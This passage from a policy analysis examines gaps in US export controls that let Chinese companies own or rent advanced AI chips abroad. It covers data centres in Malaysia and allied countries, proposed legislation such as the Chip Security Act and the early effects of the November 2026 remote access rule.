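The 775-project dataset records each project's host country and, where known, its operator's nationality, so it could yield a Chinese share for the 18 allies, but the paper doesn't publish one. According to the paper, only five countries had both American and Chinese operators (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia). Norway is the only ally among them, and American companies had the larger share there. Most of the other countries with Chinese operators were in Africa and South Asia. This suggests that Chinese operators had a small share in allied countries in 2024, at least among publicly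 announced projects. These findings don't cover Chinese companies that own chips in data centres run by others.

The 18 allies together have a fairly small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The other 18% is split between the allies and the rest of the world, including Southeast Asia and the Gulf. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, found that the share outside the United States and China was about 10%, but its dataset covers only large AI systems.

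The IFP's figures give a rough ceiling for the compute that Chinese companies rent in allied countries. According to iG, three-quarters of the overseas data centres that China uses are in Southeast Asia. If they also hold three-quarters of the compute, the remaining quarter is about 275,000 H100-equivalents. This figure needs some caution, because iG's article doesn't make clear whether the share applies to compute, and it wrongly calls Alibaba the owner of TikTok.

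The remaining quarter would also include any Chinese use of data centres in the United States and the Gulf. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that Chinese companies probably rent in the United States, but that they prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. The largest reported case in an allied country is Datasection's. Its 15,000 Blackwell chips, if all B200s, would be about 34,000 H100-equivalents, or an eighth of the 275,000.

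The allied share could grow if the new rules make renting harder in Southeast Asia. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, suggests that middlemen may be able to lease compute in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan instead (Hindustan Times, *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*). The remote access rule applies in both countries, but Japan is not among the five countries with the extra licence requirement.

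### Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours

If three-quarters of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia, Chinese companies use roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents there. Most of this seems to be in the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch's records of individual large data centres that three sites in Johor have about 94% of the overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants. These sites and others on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

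DayOne runs two of the Johor sites, and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, runs the third. Most of the remaining 6% is at a site in Batam owned by the American company Oracle. None of these three companies clearly has a covered parent, although DayOne's former parent in Shanghai kept a large minority stake. A count of Chinese-owned sites could therefore miss nearly all of this compute, even though a Chinese company may own chips in a building it rents.

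People in Malaysia's data centre industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That half could power about 470,000 H100s, at 1.5 megawatts per thousand chips. The true number of H100-equivalents could be lower, because data centres also contain ordinary servers, or higher, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Nvidia tells its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their services. The industry's estimate is hard to reconcile with that limit unless some data centres are well above it or aren't Nvidia partners.

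There is no reliable figure for how many chips Chinese-owned companies have in Malaysia. Alibaba has six data centres there, according to iG, but the number of advanced chips in them isn't public. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba and ByteDance applied to BIS for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without a decision. Approval would have given the two companies about as much compute abroad as all Chinese companies now rent.

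Trade figures don't identify an importer's parent. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors, the type of chip that includes the H100, in the first four months of 2025, according to Taiwanese government data in TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Some of those chips may have left again. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

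Sales figures for Singapore are even more misleading. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most of the rest went straight to another country. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that his government knew exactly how data centres there had deployed their chips. The government could presumably work out how many have a Chinese owner or user, but no such figure is public. There don't seem to be separate estimates for Indonesia or Thailand either.

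Chinese companies may already be renting less computing power in the region. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot has abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data centre capacity in Indonesia. Distributors of Nvidia's chips have reportedly told customers that they won't sell to anyone who rents computing power to Chinese companies, even in amounts well below BIS's threshold.

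## Should the gaps be closed, and by what means?

The remote access rule deals with the largest known source of overseas computing power for Chinese companies, but six gaps remain:

- *Buyers inside the United States.* A Chinese company's American subsidiary can buy any number of advanced chips there without an export licence.
- *Unlisted affiliates.* BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule, so Entity List restrictions don't automatically apply to a listed company's separate subsidiaries.
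- *Share sales after delivery.* A Chinese company can apparently take over a business that already has chips without asking BIS.
- *Parents outside Country Group D:5.* The headquarters rule doesn't cover a company whose ultimate parent is in Singapore or Abu Dhabi, even if Chinese investors have a lot of influence over that parent.
- *Allied export laws.* These laws ignore ownership, so BIS has to enforce its ownership rules in allied countries largely alone.
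- *Small rentals.* Chinese companies can use up to 12 million TPP in a data centre, or 757 H100s, before the remote access rule applies.

The RiCloud and Aivres cases show that Chinese-owned companies have bought chips inside the United States. There is much less public evidence about the other gaps, and some are inferred only from the wording of the rules.

### Rules about owners

BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule but never withdrawn it, so it will return on 10 January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again. The headquarters rule already covers most of the subsidiaries that want advanced chips, so the Affiliates Rule would mainly add control over their ordinary data centre equipment.

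If the only aim is to control AI chips, restoring the rule looks likely to do more harm than good. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that China responded to the rule in 2025 with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, though it was also responding to American tariffs. China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, and American arms makers need the magnets. A listed owner could also escape the rule by selling shares until it held 49%.

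Defining "ultimate parent" would be easier, and BIS could do it without Congress. A workable definition might cover any company or individual that holds most of a company's votes, can appoint most of its directors or can direct it by contract. Under that definition, the Shenzhen company that keeps 40% of the Irish leasing business and picks its board would be an ultimate parent, and so would the Shanghai businesswoman who owns a Dutch company directly.

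Suppliers would benefit from a clear definition as much as BIS would, and they can ask for one in their comments on the remote access rule. Morrison Foerster already suggests that companies comment on the 12 million threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. Companies such as DayOne would lose the most, because they would have to show that a former Chinese parent with a large minority stake no longer controls them. A definition would still miss secret agreements, and anyone designing a company structure could use it to see exactly what to avoid.

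The gap left by share sales is harder to close. BIS could declare that a change of ultimate parent counts as a transfer (in-country), but the Export Control Reform Act defines such a transfer as a change of end use or end user, so a court might reject that reading. Allied governments can more easily block a takeover through investment screening.

### Sales inside the United States

Senators John Curtis and Lisa Blunt Rochester want tighter rules on sales to the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Because domestic sales are not exports, Congress would probably have to create a new licence for these sales.

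Such a licence would cover RiCloud and Aivres directly. If it applied to every server, thousands of distributors would have to check who owned their customers, and the United States has just stopped collecting most of that information. Congress could limit the requirement to large orders of advanced chips, which would affect far fewer companies.

A subsidiary that couldn't buy chips could still rent them. Engadget's *TikTok’s AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips* cites a 2024 report that ByteDance was renting H100s from Oracle in the United States to train AI models. Alibaba and Tencent, which had American data centres of their own, were reportedly discussing similar deals. Two small cloud companies turned down Chinese customers because the business seemed to go against the spirit of the controls. The Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies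 verify their foreign customers' identities, but most of the companies objected and the proposal stalled.

In May 2026, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. Six months later, BIS restricted only foreign data centres. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS cover American data centres too, so a licence for domestic sales would work much better if Congress also passed that bill.

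### Licences for whole countries

A country-wide licence requirement avoids most of the difficulty of tracing a parent company. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council supported this approach for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil when they wrote the November rule. BIS sees each application before the chips are shipped and can attach conditions, such as a duty to report a later change of owner.

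This method also affects companies with no link to China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries. If the halt covers every buyer, it cuts off supply to Malaysian hospitals as well as to Chinese companies such as Alibaba.

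Chinese customers can also go elsewhere. Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent computing power in Europe, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. BIS could respond by adding European countries to the list, but it would then be rebuilding the worldwide requirement of the Diffusion Rule, which it has just rescinded.

### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips abroad to have a way to show that nobody has diverted them. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. Sponsors of the House version include Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed that version in March 2026.

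In early December, the bill was close to becoming law. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, but both chambers still have to pass this one and the President has to sign it.

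The Trump administration has given lawmakers technical advice on the package without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). An earlier House version of one of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, passed in committee 42 to 2 in January. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it because he thought it would limit the President's freedom to act, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

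Five bills could affect foreign-owned data centres, but none of them would directly forbid a Chinese company to own one:

| Bill | Progress by early December 2026 | Main effect | What it could do about a Chinese-owned data centre in Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Agreed for the defence bill | Location or inventory checks on chips abroad | Reveal chips that leave the building |
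| AI Overwatch Act | Agreed for the defence bill | No Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; limits on remote access | Give the limits on renting a firmer basis in law |
| Match Act | Agreed for the defence bill | Pressure on allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China | Nothing directly |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January | Power for BIS to license remote access | Let BIS regulate the renting itself |
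| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate in May | Rewards for people who report illegal exports | Encourage an employee to reveal the real owner |

The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. One option relies on how long a signal takes to travel. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes it with the help of Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. The time this takes puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

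greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip that should be in Johor responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A slow response proves less, because the network may be busy. No response could mean that the chip is broken, unplugged or in China, but BIS would at least know which chips to ask about.

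These checks could expose the kind of smuggling that investigators suspect in the Megaspeed case. Early in 2026, at the FBI's request, Indonesian police searched premises of the company's local subsidiary. They found server racks, apparently still packed, but no AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). An Indonesian official said investigators believed that much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet. Regular location checks might have detected such a transfer within days. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

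Location checks don't address foreign ownership. In the Rotterdam example, all 1,000 chips would pass every day because they are where they should be, but the checks wouldn't reveal that the leasing company's parent is in Shenzhen or that the customer's parent is in Beijing.

They could also fail at their main purpose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that under the House committee's text, "periodic" inspections could be enough. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and the department must do so only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, notes that the department could act sooner. As worded, the requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it seems to leave out chips that are already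 abroad and stay with the same user.

Nvidia used to resist chip tracking, and an industry group it belongs to called the idea untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require *neoclouds* (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for government audits. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the company also indicated it might support limits on sales to American adversaries. The software requirement makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible, although a seller has an obvious incentive not to examine its own customers too closely.

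### Help from allied countries

Washington's main proposal for matching laws, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking equipment rather than data centres. American officials would negotiate with countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then apply American controls abroad. The Dutch government has a lot to lose, because ASML, the Dutch equipment maker, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. If the United States uses up its influence on chipmaking equipment, it may have less left to bargain over who owns data centres.

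An allied law on data centres could require a licence to install more than a certain amount of computing power for a company with a covered parent. It would apply to purchases, takeovers and rentals, and a local court could enforce it without deciding whether American law applied in its country. But the 18 allies would have to pass such laws separately, and China could retaliate against the first few, as it did against the Netherlands over Nexperia. Chinese companies could also move to whichever ally was slowest to pass its law.

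A more modest law would only require disclosure. Malaysia is planning one, and European governments could ask data centres to report the head office of each chip owner's ultimate parent. That would be more useful for the headquarters rule than the registers of individual beneficial owners that transparency campaigners want to improve, and a company's head office is much less private than an individual's shareholding. People who lie to a register would probably lie in these reports too, so someone would have to check them.

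### How much can BIS enforce?

Most of these remedies would give BIS more work. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026. It has fewer than 600 employees to handle all the goods it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2025 it had one export control officer, based in Singapore, for South-East Asia and Australia. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in its fourth quarter, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, which is about BIS's annual budget every four hours.

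Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office that controls on hardware had already stretched BIS thin. The November rule added licence applications and monthly reports for five countries, as well as applications from data centres with existing Chinese customers. Tracing a single company in the British Virgin Islands could take an employee away from these applications and reports for a week.

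The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would get some of this information from insiders. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that a person whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, and that BIS would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days. If a supplier made an illegal sale worth $100 million, the maximum civil penalty would be about $200 million, and the reward would be between $20 million and $60 million. That would give a finance manager who has seen who really gives the orders a strong reason to talk. BIS would also have to read many worthless tips.

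A larger staff wouldn't help if political leaders held cases back. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

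### Would closing the gaps slow Chinese AI?

Supporters of closing the gaps argue that the controls make little sense if a Chinese company can't buy a chip but can use the same chip in another country. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the remote access rule, saying that America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

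There is good evidence that Chinese developers value these chips. In November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asia, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a *Financial Times* report in The Irish Times. A data centre operator in Singapore told the *Financial Times* that customers came because "you need the best chips to train the most cutting-edge models". King calculates that even a modest share of the American companies' cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's AI computing power.

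DeepSeek is a counterexample. The same newspaper report says it trains its models in China, with help from Huawei engineers. But it does so partly on Nvidia chips it bought before the controls, and a newer company can't build up a stockpile like that. Tan also questions how much individual renters gain. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one at the frontier. Since INF Tech had almost seven times the BIS threshold, that is a good argument against worrying about small rentals, but it doesn't apply to Alibaba or ByteDance.

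After the October 2023 rule, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, advised against restricting what American cloud companies rent to Chinese customers. It thought few Chinese companies would want to rent while their own chips were not far behind, and that the headquarters rule had already dealt with the more worrying case, Chinese cloud companies' data centres abroad. The first reason no longer holds because demand has since grown enormously, but the second still supports giving ownership priority over renting.

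Opponents argue that the controls give China's chipmakers a captive market. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, said the remote access rule would slow Chinese AI companies but was "great news" for Chinese chipmakers (Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has thanked President Trump and said overtaking the United States is only a "matter of time". In August 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu said it was running one of its models for customers on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips (Global Times, *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*).

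Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, though, and Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training. David Feith of the Hudson Institute argues that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He says Huawei's newest chip still trails the H100, which came out in 2022. Beijing was also pushing companies towards Chinese chips long before the remote access rule, so Huawei would have had that support even if the gaps had stayed open. The objection is probably right about the 2030s but weak about the next year or two. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Pak that Chinese chip supply could start to catch up with demand in 2027.

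One objection to closing the gaps is that a Chinese company can lose rented computing power overnight, but not computing power it has built itself. Tan writes that Washington could quickly cut China's AI capacity in a crisis by banning cloud access, but "only once". American intelligence agencies may also learn from Chinese customers of American cloud companies, because US law lets the agencies collect information from those companies about foreigners abroad.

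One argument against the remote access rule is that Washington could order cloud providers to cut off Chinese customers who rent chips. The usual reply is that this power is useless if nobody dares to use it, and that Chinese companies can train several generations of models while Washington waits. Both points have some force. But the argument applies only to renting, since a company in Shenzhen that owns chips in Rotterdam doesn't depend on a cloud provider. Someone who opposes the rule for this reason should therefore want stricter rules on Chinese-owned data centres.

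### Who else would pay?

People in the industry think about half of Malaysia's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, so data centre companies in South-East Asia stand to lose a great deal. Tan notes that much of the region's computing power is committed to Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years. Lenders are also getting nervous. DayOne is ending its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, which rented 18 megawatts, enough for about 12,000 H100s. It has also put a planned stock market listing on hold, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. Singapore, where DayOne has its head office, has an interest in both keeping such companies in business and keeping smugglers out.

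American customers could replace some of the lost business. The largest American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, by Tan's figures, and they are short of capacity at home. But a data centre that has installed chips for one Chinese customer may not be in the right place, or be secure enough, for an American one. Nvidia is better protected, because its American customers can buy most of what it can't sell elsewhere. It still warned in July that limits on remote access could have "a material impact" on its business.

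Operators might also turn to Chinese chips, which don't come with American conditions. For now, China has few to export. If that changes, a rule that makes American chips troublesome for ordinary Malaysian companies could help Huawei more than one aimed only at Chinese customers.

China's government calls the remote access rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Its foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" in November without naming any. China's rare earth restrictions of 2025 show that it can hurt countries and companies that had no part in the decision.

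Stricter ownership checks could also lead to discrimination. A supplier that faces heavy penalties for missing a Chinese parent company may avoid anyone with a Chinese name. In a similar case involving hiring, General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims by the US Justice Department that its export control checks had discriminated against some workers who weren't American citizens.

Defenders of the headquarters rule can fairly reply that it concerns where a company is run from, not anyone's nationality. Some personal facts are still relevant. Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs* reports that the chief executive of RiCloud's parent has a degree from a Chinese military college. Unlike a birthplace, the degree is a reason to ask more questions about the company's customers, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing. BIS could reduce the risk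 of discrimination by publishing a list of the documents that establish a parent company's identity and protecting suppliers that check them in good faith.

### The first weeks of the remote access rule

The remote access rule had been in force for 16 days on 5 December 2026. Three early reports bear on these arguments.

Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It was already late before the rule. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' growing success at preventing *distillation*, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. The source expected the new restrictions to add to the delay, perhaps pushing the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

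In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that distillation matters most in the later stages of training, when developers refine an existing model, while overseas computing power matters most for the huge first stage, which a flagship model needs. A model that was nearly finished when the rule took effect is therefore a poor test of the rule.

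Moonshot's $150 million Indonesian deal to rent Nvidia's B300 chips, which it abandoned after the rule came out, is better evidence. The company had agreed to pay about half, or $75 million, in advance, compared with the usual 15%, or $22.5 million, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). A company with a good alternative at home wouldn't offer such terms.

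Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the interval could stretch to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power, and that Chinese data centres couldn't make up the shortfall. This forecast supports the argument that access abroad matters, but it comes from one person, and Moonshot depends more on rented chips than most of its rivals. The company also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, which fits the Huawei objection.

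The third report is that Nvidia's distributors won't supply anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese companies. That is much stricter than the 49% limit on Chinese customers that Nvidia gave data centre operators earlier in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If the distributors follow through, they have lowered the threshold from 757 H100s to zero, closing the gap for small rentals without a change in the law. They have also cut off customers that BIS chose not to restrict, such as a Malaysian cloud company with one Chinese-owned shoe shop among its clients. Suppliers could loosen this policy as soon as they feel safer.

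The rule may not be the only cause of these changes. It came out in November, the same month that BIS listed Megaspeed and Congress summoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify, so suppliers had other reasons to avoid Chinese customers.

In the first two weeks, companies have cancelled contracts and suppliers have turned customers away. It is too early to tell whether Chinese models will get worse, because developers need months to train one and the models due this winter used computing power from before the rule. It is also too early to tell whether Huawei will gain, since a chip factory takes years to build. BIS said in guidance on 1 December that it would review applications from existing data centres case by case. If it approves most of them before the 17 February deadline, Moonshot may have given up its Indonesian chips too soon.
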